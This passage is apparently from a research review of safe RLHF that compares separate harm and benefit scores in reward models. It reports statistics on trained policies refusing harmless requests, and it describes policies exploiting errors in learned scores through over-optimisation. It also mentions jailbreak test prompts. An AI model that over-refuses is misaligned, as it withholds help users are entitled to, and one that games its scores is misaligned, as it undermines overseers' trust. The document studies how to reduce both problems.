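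Many were the same neurons. The helpful and harmless sets overlapped by about 50%, measured as the neurons in both sets divided by the neurons in either, compared with 30% for random sets spread over the layers in the same way. The researchers then ablated different groups in the mixed models:

| Neurons ablated in the mixed model | Change on harmlessness tests | Change on helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
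| In both sets | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Only in the harmless set | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Only in the helpful set | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

With an overlap of 50%, the shared group is about twice as large as either of the others, so size explains some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

Shared neurons could benefit both aims if they detected something useful to each, such as whether a response is on topic. To test this, Tanwar and Atanasova copied the activity of the shared neurons from each specialist into the mixed model. They scored a test +1 if both copies moved the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The average was −0.5 on harmlessness tests, compared with about +0.4 for randomly chosen neurons, which suggests that the two specialists used the same neurons in incompatible ways. On helpfulness tests,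 random neurons averaged +0.09 and the shared neurons averaged −0.04, which is too close to zero to establish a conflict.

This is the best available evidence that training on both aims can damage a single-score model, but it comes from very small models and one dataset. That dataset's red-teaming prompts make the two aims conflict more often than they would in ordinary use. Tanwar and Atanasova also didn't test a model with separate heads for harm and benefit. Separate heads would give developers two scores, but both would be computed from one shared network, which is where the conflict occurred. Only two separate networks, like Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models, would rule out that conflict.

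### Whether size solves the problem

Bai and colleagues had examined the same conflict in much larger models. They trained single-score reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data, varying the share of each from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Each mixture contained 42,000 comparisons. Larger models did better on both kinds of test at once, and their results depended less on the exact mixture.

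In a second experiment, they gave each harmlessness comparison more weight in training. This weight applies to the labels, unlike the harm weight μ, which applies to finished scores. Raising it from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model but only 1.5% in the largest. They suggest that a large model in effect identifies the kind of request, then scores the response by the standard for that kind. If so, one output can serve both aims because the network has learned when to apply each.

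Tanwar and Atanasova's accuracy figures partly agree. On held-out comparisons from the training dataset, the 135-million-parameter mixed model was about 6 points less accurate than specialists of the same size, while the 1.7-billion-parameter mixed model was only about 1 point less accurate. In the older model family, though, the accuracy difference didn't shrink with size, and the largest model's results varied widely between training runs. Bai and colleagues also found that mixed training left their models slightly underconfident, a milder form of the shrunken gaps in the small models.

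Today's reward models usually have far more than 1.7 billion parameters, so this kind of interference is a weak reason to separate harm from benefit in them. The other reasons still apply to large models, because a single score has no zero point for harm and a developer can't tell whether a low score means "dangerous" or "useless".

Comparisons of accuracy between single-score and multi-objective models don't settle the question either. Wen and colleagues' test was set up in a way that favoured separate heads. ArmoRM did well on RewardBench when it came out in 2024, but by January 2025 it was 20th on the leaderboard from which Christian and colleagues drew their sample, behind four other models with 8 billion parameters and one with 3 billion. These models differ in training data and design, and Christian and colleagues found that the underlying language model also affects the scores. A fair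 test would train both designs from the same language model on the same labels, then score them on people's overall verdicts and on harm and benefit separately.

### When the judge is an AI model

Developers increasingly use language models to judge responses. GPT-4 suggested labels for Ji and colleagues' dataset, and GPT-4o supplied Wen and colleagues' ratings. A reward model trained on such labels can reproduce an asymmetry in human judgments only if the AI judge has the same asymmetry.

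Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked language models to rate how good or bad it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to 50. They treat the ratings only as outputs and do not claim that the models feel anything. When each sum came in a separate prompt, eight of nine chat models rated gains more intensely than equal losses, and the ninth gave a mixed result. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the eight, put wins of £6 or more at the top of the scale but losses of the same size only about halfway to the bottom. The researchers based the task on a human experiment in which people rated gains and losses about equally.

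The ratings also rose very steeply for small amounts and then flattened. The exponent α in Kahneman and Tversky's function is about 0.88 for people but was between 0.01 and 0.37 for the models, so some models rated a small win almost as highly as a large one. Both patterns changed when the researchers had two of the models rate all the sums together in one prompt. Their ratings became nearly proportional to the amounts. One model stopped giving more weight to gains than to losses, and the other gave slightly more weight to losses.

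The models' choices gave different results from their ratings. When offered gambles over the same sums, the models had a loss aversion λ between 0.88 and 1.59. Someone who treats gains and losses alike has a λ of 1, and the human average is 1.955. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) also found little loss aversion in Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers. Reasoning also made models' choices fit von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of rational choice better. In that respect, a single scale may suit a reasoning AI judge better than a human judge.

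Preference labels are choices, so the results on choices are more relevant to most AI feedback than the results on ratings. Suppose the choice results also held for harm. An AI judge with a λ of 1 would score the two responses to the drain question equally and pick at random. A person with the average human λ would score B almost 5 points above A and, under the Bradley-Terry model, would pick B about 99% of the time. A developer who replaced the person with the AI judge would lose nearly all of that preference for B without having decided to.

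But neither study tested harm, and there are good reasons to doubt that the results apply to it. The models judged small sums of money that they themselves would win or lose. An AI judge that reads a recipe for toxic gas is assessing a danger to other people, usually with written instructions about what counts as harmful, and its developers have probably trained it to avoid such content. It could easily give harm more weight than people do. Marks and Vollberg also found the preference for gains in a model that hadn't been trained as an assistant, and suggest that it may come from the large share of positive words in ordinary text. Safety training could override such a tendency in judgments about harm but leave it in place for money.

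The instructions given to an AI judge may matter more than any built-in asymmetry. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act as if it were afraid, it turned down every gamble that could lose money, including very favourable ones. A developer who asks an AI judge to be cautious could get a similarly extreme result. The number of responses the judge sees at once also matters. If harm ratings flatten as the money ratings did, a judge that sees one response at a time would rate a minor harm almost as severely as a major one. Showing it several responses together might restore the difference, but the ratings would then depend partly on which responses the developer included.

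## How the trained models behave

Two problems recur when developers train a policy with a separate harm score. The policy may refuse harmless requests, or it may give a few dangerous answers even though its average harm score is good. Researchers have proposed fixes for both and usually test them against Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF. The models in these studies have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, so the results are better evidence of how the designs differ than of how often today's assistants misbehave.

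### Why a separate harm score can lead to refusals

A refusal is nearly always safe. If a cost model keeps giving lower harm scores to safer responses, with no floor, a refusal can get a higher total score than a useful answer that is already safe. In the blocked drain example, with the harm limit at zero, response B (the plunger) has a benefit of 3 and a harm score of −4. Suppose a refusal has a benefit of 0 and a harm score of −10. With a harm weight of μ, the plunger scores 3 + 4μ and the refusal scores 10μ, so the refusal scores higher whenever μ is above 0.5.

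One solution is to count only harm above the limit. Both responses then have a harm of zero, so the plunger response scores 3 and the other scores 0, whatever the weight on harm. OpenAI's safe-completion training instead gives good refusals credit for being helpful.

XSTest, a benchmark by Röttger and colleagues, measures over-refusal with 450 prompts. 250 are safe but contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). The other 200 are similar prompts that a model should decline, so a model can't do well by answering everything or by refusing everything. OR-Bench does the same on a larger scale, with about 80,000 machine-written prompts that look harmful but aren't, and a smaller set of harmful ones.

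In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on the PKU-SafeRLHF data with five methods. They used a simpler measure, counting how often each model refused ordinary factual questions. They also had GPT-4o rate helpfulness and harmlessness, with higher ratings being better.

| Method | Treatment of the two aims | Refusals | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
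|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Two scores and a harm limit | 21.2% | 5.94 | 8.44 |
| Reward Soup | One policy for each aim, then merged | 18.9% | 5.81 | 8.60 |
| Preference vectors | Separate changes to the model, then added | 10.1% | 6.09 | 8.04 |
| Safe-first DPO | One ordering of each pair | 6.7% | 5.60 | 6.53 |
| BFPO | One ranking that combines both aims | 6.5% | 5.42 | 5.94 |

The two methods that merge the aims into one ordering refused least and had the lowest harmlessness ratings. Separate scores may not explain this difference, because the methods also differ in how they train. Safe RLHF and Reward Soup use reinforcement learning against learned scores, while the other three methods train directly on comparisons. When Liang and colleagues built preference vectors with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in Safe RLHF, the refusal rate rose from 10.1% to 69.8%. Both versions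 kept the two aims separate, so the training algorithm can greatly affect how often a model refuses. Liang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning over-optimises the harmlessness score.

The safety results also differed somewhat between evaluators. Perspective API, a tool that rates how toxic a text sounds, scored Safe RLHF's responses as slightly more toxic (0.069) than BFPO's (0.051).

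### Changing the balance after training

A developer who finds that a model refuses too often usually has to train it again with a lower harm weight. Preference vectors avoid this. Liang and colleagues start from one base model and train four copies with DPO. One copy learns to be helpful and another learns from the same comparisons with winners and losers swapped, which makes it unhelpful. The other two learn to be harmless and harmful in the same way. Subtracting the parameters of the unhelpful copy from those of the helpful one gives a helpfulness vector, $\phi_{\text{help}}$, and the other pair gives a harmlessness vector, $\phi_{\text{safe}}$. The final model has the parameters

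$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_{\text{help}}\,\phi_{\text{help}} + \eta_{\text{safe}}\,\phi_{\text{safe}},$$

and a developer can change either coefficient η in seconds. Liang and colleagues tried values between −1 and 1 on Llama-3.1-8B, and both qualities changed smoothly.

In a small human evaluation with 100 questions, preference vectors won 77.5% of their helpfulness comparisons with other methods, while Safe RLHF won 31.8%. Safe RLHF was slightly ahead on harmlessness, at 55.0% against 52.2%. The harmlessness gap on Llama-3.1-8B was much larger when scored with a published cost model trained on the same dataset (5.44 for Safe RLHF and 3.25 for preference vectors). Preference vectors therefore offer a different balance between helpfulness and harmlessness and make it easy to adjust, but they don't remove the conflict between the two. When the researchers added vectors for honesty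 and counselling skills to a 3-billion-parameter model, its helpfulness score fell from 1.39 to 1.01 and its harmlessness score from 3.59 to 2.67.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents LARA, a method that leaves the model unchanged. In its simplest form, the model writes 20 responses to a prompt and the system sends the one with the highest $r - \mu C$. The harm weight $\mu$ comes from the dual function that Huang and colleagues also used, calculated from 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. Average harm never increases as the weight rises, so a binary search finds the right weight quickly.

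A test on Llama-3.2-3B shows what successively tighter limits require:

| Limit on average harm | Required harm weight μ | Resulting average harm |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None is enough | |

At a limit of −4.50, helpfulness hardly affects which response LARA chooses. LARA can't meet a limit of −5.00 because it can only choose among responses that the model already writes. The limits don't have a fixed meaning, because the cost models were trained on comparisons without safety labels, which don't set a zero point. The chosen limit was −4 for Llama but 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B.

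The researchers evaluated the responses with published reward and cost models instead of the ones that chose the responses. On 1,024 test prompts, LARA's harm weight gave a better balance than no weight or a much larger one, but Safe RLHF still did best. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of LARA's responses barely changed with the harm weight. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73 across methods, compared with 0.13 for the published models, which suggests that it was largely rating overall quality. The researchers therefore trust the published models more. But the flat ratings could also mean that the weight affected the scores more than anything a reader would notice.

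### When safe answers offset harmful ones

Adjusting the harm weight doesn't solve the other recurring problem, which is that a limit on average cost lets safe responses offset unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. In its example, one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, so the average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero even though the second response exceeds it.

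To see whether this happens in training, Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average cost was already below zero but whose responses were unsafe nearly half the time. Training with an average limit brought little further improvement in safety, because the limit was already satisfied. Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each negative cost with zero before averaging:

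$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \mu\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C(x, y), 0)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

In the example, the harm term is now (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5 instead of −2.5. Once a response is safe, training rewards only its helpfulness, so refusals no longer get a bonus. The weight μ rises after every batch that contains an unsafe response, up to a cap, and never falls.

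Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B and Llama-3.2-3B on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, using the reward and cost models published by Dai and colleagues. They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety in separate stages using methods like DPO.

| Starting model | Method | Safe, according to the training cost model | Safe, according to GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
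|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0% | 23.7% | |
| | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| | SACPO | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| | RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 41.6% | 22.0% | |
| | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| | SACPO | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
| | RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

RePO produced the largest share of safe responses, 96.1% as graded by the cost model and 72.0% as graded by GPT-4, without lowering helpfulness. GPT-4 graded a partly different set of prompts, which may explain some of the gap. The cost model's figure is also less trustworthy, because the same model was used to train the policy. The comparison with Safe RLHF only approximately isolates the effect of clipping, because RePO also updates its weight differently, though Peng and colleagues treat it as a test of the clipping alone.

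HC-RLHF, from Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deals with chance instead. A policy can appear to meet a limit because the sample of prompts happened to be easy. The method therefore sets some prompts aside before training. It trains the policy under a stricter limit than the real one, then scores the policy's responses to the reserved prompts and calculates an upper bound on average harm:

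$$U = \bar{C} + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

Here $\bar{C}$ is the average cost of the $m$ responses, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. The developer chooses δ, the acceptable probability of releasing a policy whose true average cost exceeds the limit. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns no policy.

With an average cost of −0.5, a standard deviation of 10 and δ = 0.1, a sample of 1,000 responses gives an upper bound on the average cost of about −0.1, so the policy meets a limit of zero. If the sample has only 100 responses, the bound rises to 0.8 and the policy fails. But the test only limits the average, so a policy that gives costs of −10 and 5 equally often would have a bound of about −2.2 on 1,000 responses and pass easily.

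The researchers compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, using the same preference data, reward models and cost models for both methods. On 100 test prompts for the Llama model, GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF 55 times and Safe RLHF 30 times on helpfulness. On harmlessness, it preferred HC-RLHF 46 times and Safe RLHF 29 times. HC-RLHF also met all five cost limits between 0 and −12, with one run per limit, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

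To check the guarantee, they ran the method 30 times with δ = 0.1 on the smallest model and found no failures. A method with a true failure rate of 10% would pass all 30 runs only about 4% of the time, so this is reasonable evidence that the guarantee holds for the cost model's scores. But they dropped the safety labels that Dai and colleagues had used to set the zero point, so an average cost below zero doesn't establish that typical responses are safe. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts resemble the reserved ones.

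### Limiting the whole distribution of harm

RAD, from Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compares the full range of a policy's harm scores with that of the model before reinforcement learning. Imagine lining up each model's responses from least to most harmful. If the new policy has the lower cost at every position in the line, its harm is lower in the sense that statisticians call first-order stochastic dominance. RAD adds up the improvements and requires the total to reach a threshold κ:

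$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\pi}(q),\, 0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa.$$

$Q(q)$ is the cost at position $q$ in the line, and the weights $w(q)$ let a developer emphasise the harmful end.

This requirement is weaker than dominance because it counts improvements and ignores positions where the new policy is worse. Suppose the original model's responses have costs of −2, 0, 2 and 4, and the new policy's have costs of −20, −20, −20 and 8. The improvements are 18, 20, 22 and 0, which average 15. That exceeds the researchers' κ of 10, so the policy passes even though its worst response is worse than the original model's. If all the weight is on the worst quarter, the total is 0 and the policy fails. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantees hold only if the policy is no worse at any position, and say that training typically comes close to this.

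Qwen2.5-3B was trained with seven sets of weights, three times each, and compared with Safe RLHF, which used the same reward and cost models. The cost model used in training classified 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe. GPT-4o-mini then compared the models' responses to HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training.

| Where RAD puts the weight | Safe responses | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
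|---|---|---|---|
| Equally everywhere | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Around one position | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Only on the worst cases | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Rising linearly with harm | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Rising by a power of position | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Rising exponentially | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| Wang distortion, a formula from insurance | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |

Two of the seven versions of RAD had a smaller share of safe responses than Safe RLHF, although Chittepu and colleagues describe RAD as consistently safer. Those two versions also varied most between runs. Equal weights brought no improvement on HarmBench, whereas most versions that emphasised the worst cases did somewhat better than Safe RLHF. Helpfulness fell with three of the weightings, including the one based only on the worst cases, and stayed about level with the rest. The power and exponential weights look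 most promising because they improved both safety measures without a clear loss of helpfulness.

### Replacing the moving multiplier

All of these training methods still adjust a harm weight as they go. In 2024 Liu, Zheng and Sun, in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, called constrained RLHF "computationally expensive and often unstable". Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the moving weight with a fixed one that applies only when average harm exceeds the limit:

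$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) - \mu\,\max\big(J_C(\pi), 0\big).$$

If the weight μ is large enough, the penalty for breaking the limit outweighs any gain in benefit. For example, if average benefit can vary by at most 10 points and μ = 100, a policy that exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 loses more than 10 points. The researchers prove a result of this kind, but in practice they pick a moderate weight by trial and don't calculate the range of the rewards, so the formal guarantee doesn't automatically cover the policies they trained.

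The formula resembles RePO's, but it averages the costs before clipping. Costs of −10 and 5 average to −2.5, so there is no penalty. A fixed penalty of this form may be easier to train with, but it lets safe answers offset harmful ones, as Safe RLHF does.

Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model. They argue that harmfulness rankings can push a safe response's cost above zero just because another response is safer. With $k$ responses to a prompt there are $k(k-1)/2$ possible comparisons but only $k$ safety labels, so the rankings could outweigh the labels. This would be a problem if each label counted once, but Dai and colleagues' loss counts the labels of both responses in every comparison, so adding comparisons also increases how often the labels are counted.

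Their other complaint is that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to keywords. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response recommends calling a locksmith. The cost model rated this harmless reply unsafe. They replaced it with a classifier built on Llama-2-7B-chat and trained on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe. On XSTest, the classifier scored 0.91 on Safe RLHF's responses, close to the human reviewers' 0.89, while Safe RLHF's cost model scored 0.07. That 0.07 is hard to reconcile with the 95.62% accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured on their own labels. Differences in the prompts, the definition of safety or the way the researchers applied the older model may explain part of the gap. The test measures how cost models judge responses, so it doesn't directly measure how often the trained policies refuse.

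People compared the trained policies on 1,172 prompts from the researchers' test set, which includes jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Counting ties as half a win, Certifiable Safe RLHF won 54% of comparisons with Safe RLHF on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, 106 of its responses were safe, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF. The human comparisons are stronger evidence than most in this field because people judged the policies directly. But Certifiable Safe RLHF changed both the penalty and the cost model, which was trained on jailbreak examples, so the gains can't be credited to the fixed penalty.

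SafeDPO, by Kim and colleagues, doesn't use a reward model, a cost model or a multiplier. It trains on helpfulness comparisons in which both responses are also labeled safe or unsafe (*Suan*, 2026). If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps them so that the safe one becomes the preferred response (*BSO*, 2026). It then trains the policy with DPO and adds a margin for pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. *BSO* calls the margin a heuristic that doesn't follow from the training objective.

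SafeDPO's swap gives safety priority when one response is safe and the other is not but, like MidPO's relabelling, it can favour the more dangerous of two unsafe responses. The LARA researchers wrote their own version of SafeDPO because they found no public code. In their experiments on Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than SafeDPO, as scored by both the published scoring models and GPT-4o-mini.

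### Exploiting imperfect scores

Every learned score has errors, and a policy under strong training pressure tends to exploit them. The score then keeps rising after the quality it stands for has stopped improving, which is called over-optimisation. A separate harm score gives the policy a second set of errors to exploit. A cost model used during training will also repeat its mistakes when it grades the finished policy. For HC-RLHF, RAD and RePO, the checks by GPT models are therefore more informative than the share of responses that the training cost model classifies as safe.

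In 2023 Moskovitz and colleagues studied over-optimisation in rewards that combine several scores. They proposed finding the point at which each score stops tracking quality and using constraints to keep the policy from pushing the score past it. These limits apply to good qualities as well as harms, and are meant to keep each score within the range where it is reliable.

Training can also lose information when it combines accurate scores. Many developers now use an algorithm called GRPO, which has the policy write a group of responses to one prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response. If a developer adds up several rewards first, responses with the same total get the same advantage. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on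 training models to caption images, proves this for any number of rewards.

*GDPO* (2026) instead normalises each reward separately before adding, much as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends for weighted sums. For reward $n$ and response $y_i$, the formula in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) is

$$A_n(x, y_i) = \frac{r_n(x, y_i) - \text{mean}_n(x)}{\text{sd}_n(x)},$$

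where the mean and standard deviation cover the group. A final step rescales the sums across the whole batch.

Suppose there are two rewards, each 0 or 1, for being helpful and for being safe. A group of four contains one response that is both. In the first case, one of the other three is helpful but unsafe and two are safe but unhelpful. In the second case, the numbers are reversed. Before the final rescaling, the advantages are:

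| Response | Rewards added first (both cases) | Normalised separately, one unsafe | Normalised separately, two unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and safe | 1.73 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Helpful but unsafe | −0.58 | −0.73 | −0.42 |
| Safe but unhelpful | −0.58 | −0.42 | −0.73 |

Adding the harm and benefit scores before normalising them treats a dangerous answer and a useless one alike. Normalising them separately, as GDPO does, distinguishes the two and penalises the rarer fault more. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which applies these methods to AI agents for caregivers, describes this as an advantage because rare safety violations still produce a strong signal. But when most answers to a prompt are unsafe, a safe but useless answer gets the larger penalty. The effective weight on harm therefore varies with the group of answers, and is lowest on the prompts where the policy is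 most dangerous. A developer who uses GDPO for safety may need to weight harm more heavily or set a limit on it.

*GDPO* reports that normalising rewards separately prevented a collapse in training on mathematics problems. The two algorithms it compares differ mainly in when they combine the rewards, so this is a fairly clean test of combining them early or late, though both start from separate rewards. None of the safety experiments described here tests one scale against two as cleanly. Liang and colleagues come closest, with five methods trained on the same dataset, but those methods also differ in training algorithm.

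## Whether to copy the human asymmetry or correct it

Most tests of reward models and trained policies treat human judgment as the right answer. But a reward model could predict people's choices perfectly and still be a poor guide if the extra weight people give to harm is a mistake. A developer has reason to correct that weighting if they think it is a mistake, and to preserve it if they think it expresses a moral value.

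### The case that it is an error

The same outcome can look better or worse depending on the description. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When they described the results as lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. When they described the same results as deaths, only 22% chose the certain option. Both versions involved the same number of deaths, so the difference can't reflect how bad the deaths were.

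Loss aversion can also cost people money. The earlier coin flip wins 10 or loses 6. Someone with average loss aversion who refused it 100 times in a row would give up an average gain of 200 to avoid a 0.6% chance of losing money overall.

Another argument concerns omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from doing nothing. In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people about a vaccine that would protect children from a deadly flu but could itself kill. Many people refused it even when it would cause fewer deaths than the flu. Suppose the flu kills 10 children in 10,000 and the vaccine kills 5. Refusing the vaccine results in five more deaths, yet vaccinating scores 10 − 5μ, which is negative for any harm weight μ above 2, so refusing scores higher.

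For a chat assistant, refusing to answer is an omission. A judge with this bias may mark down first-aid instructions that carry a small risk but accept a refusal that leaves an injured person at greater risk. If a reward model copies the judge, training on that reward model will push the policy to refuse.

People can try to compensate for such tendencies. Corns gives the example of an angry person who deliberately thinks about the good points of whoever angered them. A developer could similarly lower the harm weight, but would need to know by how much. If Corns is right that the general negativity bias is too vague to test, no single correction exists.

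### The case that it is a value

Many people believe the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help. The medical principle "first, do no harm" puts a doctor's duty not to injure patients ahead of the duty to benefit them. Most people also think a surgeon must not kill one healthy person to give their organs to five dying patients, even though four more people would survive. On this view, a higher weight on harm is part of morality, and a developer who removed it would make the model worse.

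The vaccine and surgeon cases differ in who bears the harm. The vaccine endangers the same child it protects, so the parent can compare its risk with the disease's. The surgeon's operation harms a healthy person who gains nothing from it and hasn't agreed to it. Extra weight on harm is therefore easier to defend when the harm falls on people who don't share the benefit, as with a plan to rob a bank.

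Some harms, such as death, also can't be undone, whereas a user who gets a needless refusal can ask again or look elsewhere, though this takes time. The danger is greater with AI systems because thousands of copies of one model may make the same mistake at once. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model a population of identical agents that all choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In their example, the environment rewards the task 80% of the time and the rule 20%, and only agents that take the rewarded action survive.

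An agent that always chooses the task has the best chance of reward in any one round. But if every copy does so, the population dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule, and its chance of lasting ten rounds is about 11%. The population grows fastest in the long run if 80% of the copies choose the task and 20% follow the rule. This is a reason to avoid risking ruin rather than to avoid harm as such, since a population that always followed the rule would die out even sooner. The argument assumes that every copy faces the same conditions and that a single mistake is fatal.

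More basically, bad experiences may matter more than good ones. Corns describes an argument by the philosopher Adam Shriver that pain and pleasure contribute differently to well-being, because unpleasant feelings have a built-in connection to motivation that pleasant ones lack. If he is right, giving harm some extra weight would be accurate. However, Shriver uses the negativity bias as important evidence, so Corns's criticism of it weakens his argument.

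### A user's own losses and harm to others

Loss aversion and the duty not to harm can both raise the harm weight, but for different reasons. Loss aversion concerns what people want for themselves. If a user is strongly loss-averse about their savings, an assistant giving financial advice should take this into account, but also explain what repeated caution will cost them. The user can then decide how much risk to take.

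How much a user dislikes their own losses doesn't affect how much harm they can justifiably do to others. A gambler who treats gains and losses alike has no more right to endanger a neighbour than a cautious person. Most estimates of λ come from choices about the participant's own money, so a developer can't use them to determine how much harm to others should count.

A developer can handle this with two harm weights, one for harm to the user and one for harm to other people. In the blocked drain example, response A has a benefit of 8 and a harm of 5. Suppose 3 points of that harm fall on the user and 2 on a neighbour who might breathe in the gas. With a weight of 1 for the user and 3 for the neighbour, A scores 8 − 3 − 6 = −1 and loses to the plunger, which scores 3. If all 5 points fell on the user, the two responses would tie, so a single harm score of 5 isn't enough to rank them.

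A developer also has to avoid counting the same asymmetry twice. If judges already weigh harms more heavily than benefits when they choose the better response overall, a reward model trained on their choices includes that extra weight. Subtracting a separate penalty for harm then makes the model penalize harm more than the judges did.

### Counterfactual harm

Separate harm scores usually come from asking people how harmful a response is, without defining harm mathematically. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, supply a definition. An action harms a person if they end up worse off than they would otherwise have been. To calculate the harm, one compares the person's actual well-being, $U_{\text{actual}}$, with the well-being they would have had under some default action, $U_{\text{default}}$:

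$$h = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; U_{\text{default}} - U_{\text{actual}})\big], \qquad b = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; U_{\text{actual}} - U_{\text{default}})\big].$$

The average is over the outcomes the same person might have had under the default. Benefit, $b$, counts the cases in which the person is better off, and harm, $h$, counts the cases in which they are worse off.

The first example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have survived without it.

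| | Recovery rate | Benefit | Harm | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Benefit minus harm always equals the average improvement over the default, so someone who cares only about average well-being is indifferent between the two treatments. Richens and colleagues write that doctors favour treatment 1, and they represent this preference by subtracting harm a second time:

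$$V = U_{\text{actual}} - (\mu - 1)\,h.$$

If μ is the harm weight, the factor μ − 1 is called *harm aversion*. On average, maximising $V$ is the same as maximising $b - \mu h$, so a harm aversion of 0 corresponds to a harm weight of 1. With a harm weight of 2, treatment 1 scores 0.3 and treatment 2 scores 0.2.

Breaking a tie in favour of the harmless treatment causes no extra deaths, but harm aversion can also lead to more deaths. With the same weight of 2, a harmless treatment with a recovery rate of 71% would score 0.21 and beat treatment 2, although nine more patients in every hundred would die. Someone who believes in a strict duty not to harm may accept this result, but someone worried about omission bias will see it as the same mistake as in the vaccine case, since every patient would have had a better chance with treatment 2.

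Sometimes a large reduction in harm requires giving up very little benefit. Richens and colleagues applied the definition to a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole and found that lowering the dose from the most effective level could reduce harm by 90% while reducing the improvement in symptoms by only 2%.

### Why harm aversion differs from risk aversion

Their investment example involves Alice, who puts $80 into the stock market and expects an average return of $100 with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her $80. The default is to leave it alone. Richens and colleagues compare an assistant that maximises the average return with a risk-averse one, which subtracts a penalty for variance, and a harm-averse one. The choices for some particular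 settings are:

| What the assistant maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| Average return | Multiplies the investment by 20 |
| Average return − 0.002 × variance | Multiplies it by 2.5 |
| Average return − 0.004 × variance | Cancels it |
| Benefit − 2 × harm | Multiplies it by 20 |
| Benefit − 13 × harm | Adds the certain $10 |

The risk-averse assistant never makes the clever trade, whatever the size of its risk penalty. The trade doesn't change the variance, so a mildly risk-averse assistant does better by enlarging the investment, and a strongly risk-averse one does better by cancelling it. Cancelling removes the risk but also takes away gains Alice would have made. The harm-averse assistant counts those missed gains as harm, but not losses the market would have caused anyway.

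Loss aversion differs from harm aversion in a similar way. A loss-averse assistant compares each result with a fixed reference point, so it counts even a market loss that it did nothing to cause or enlarge.

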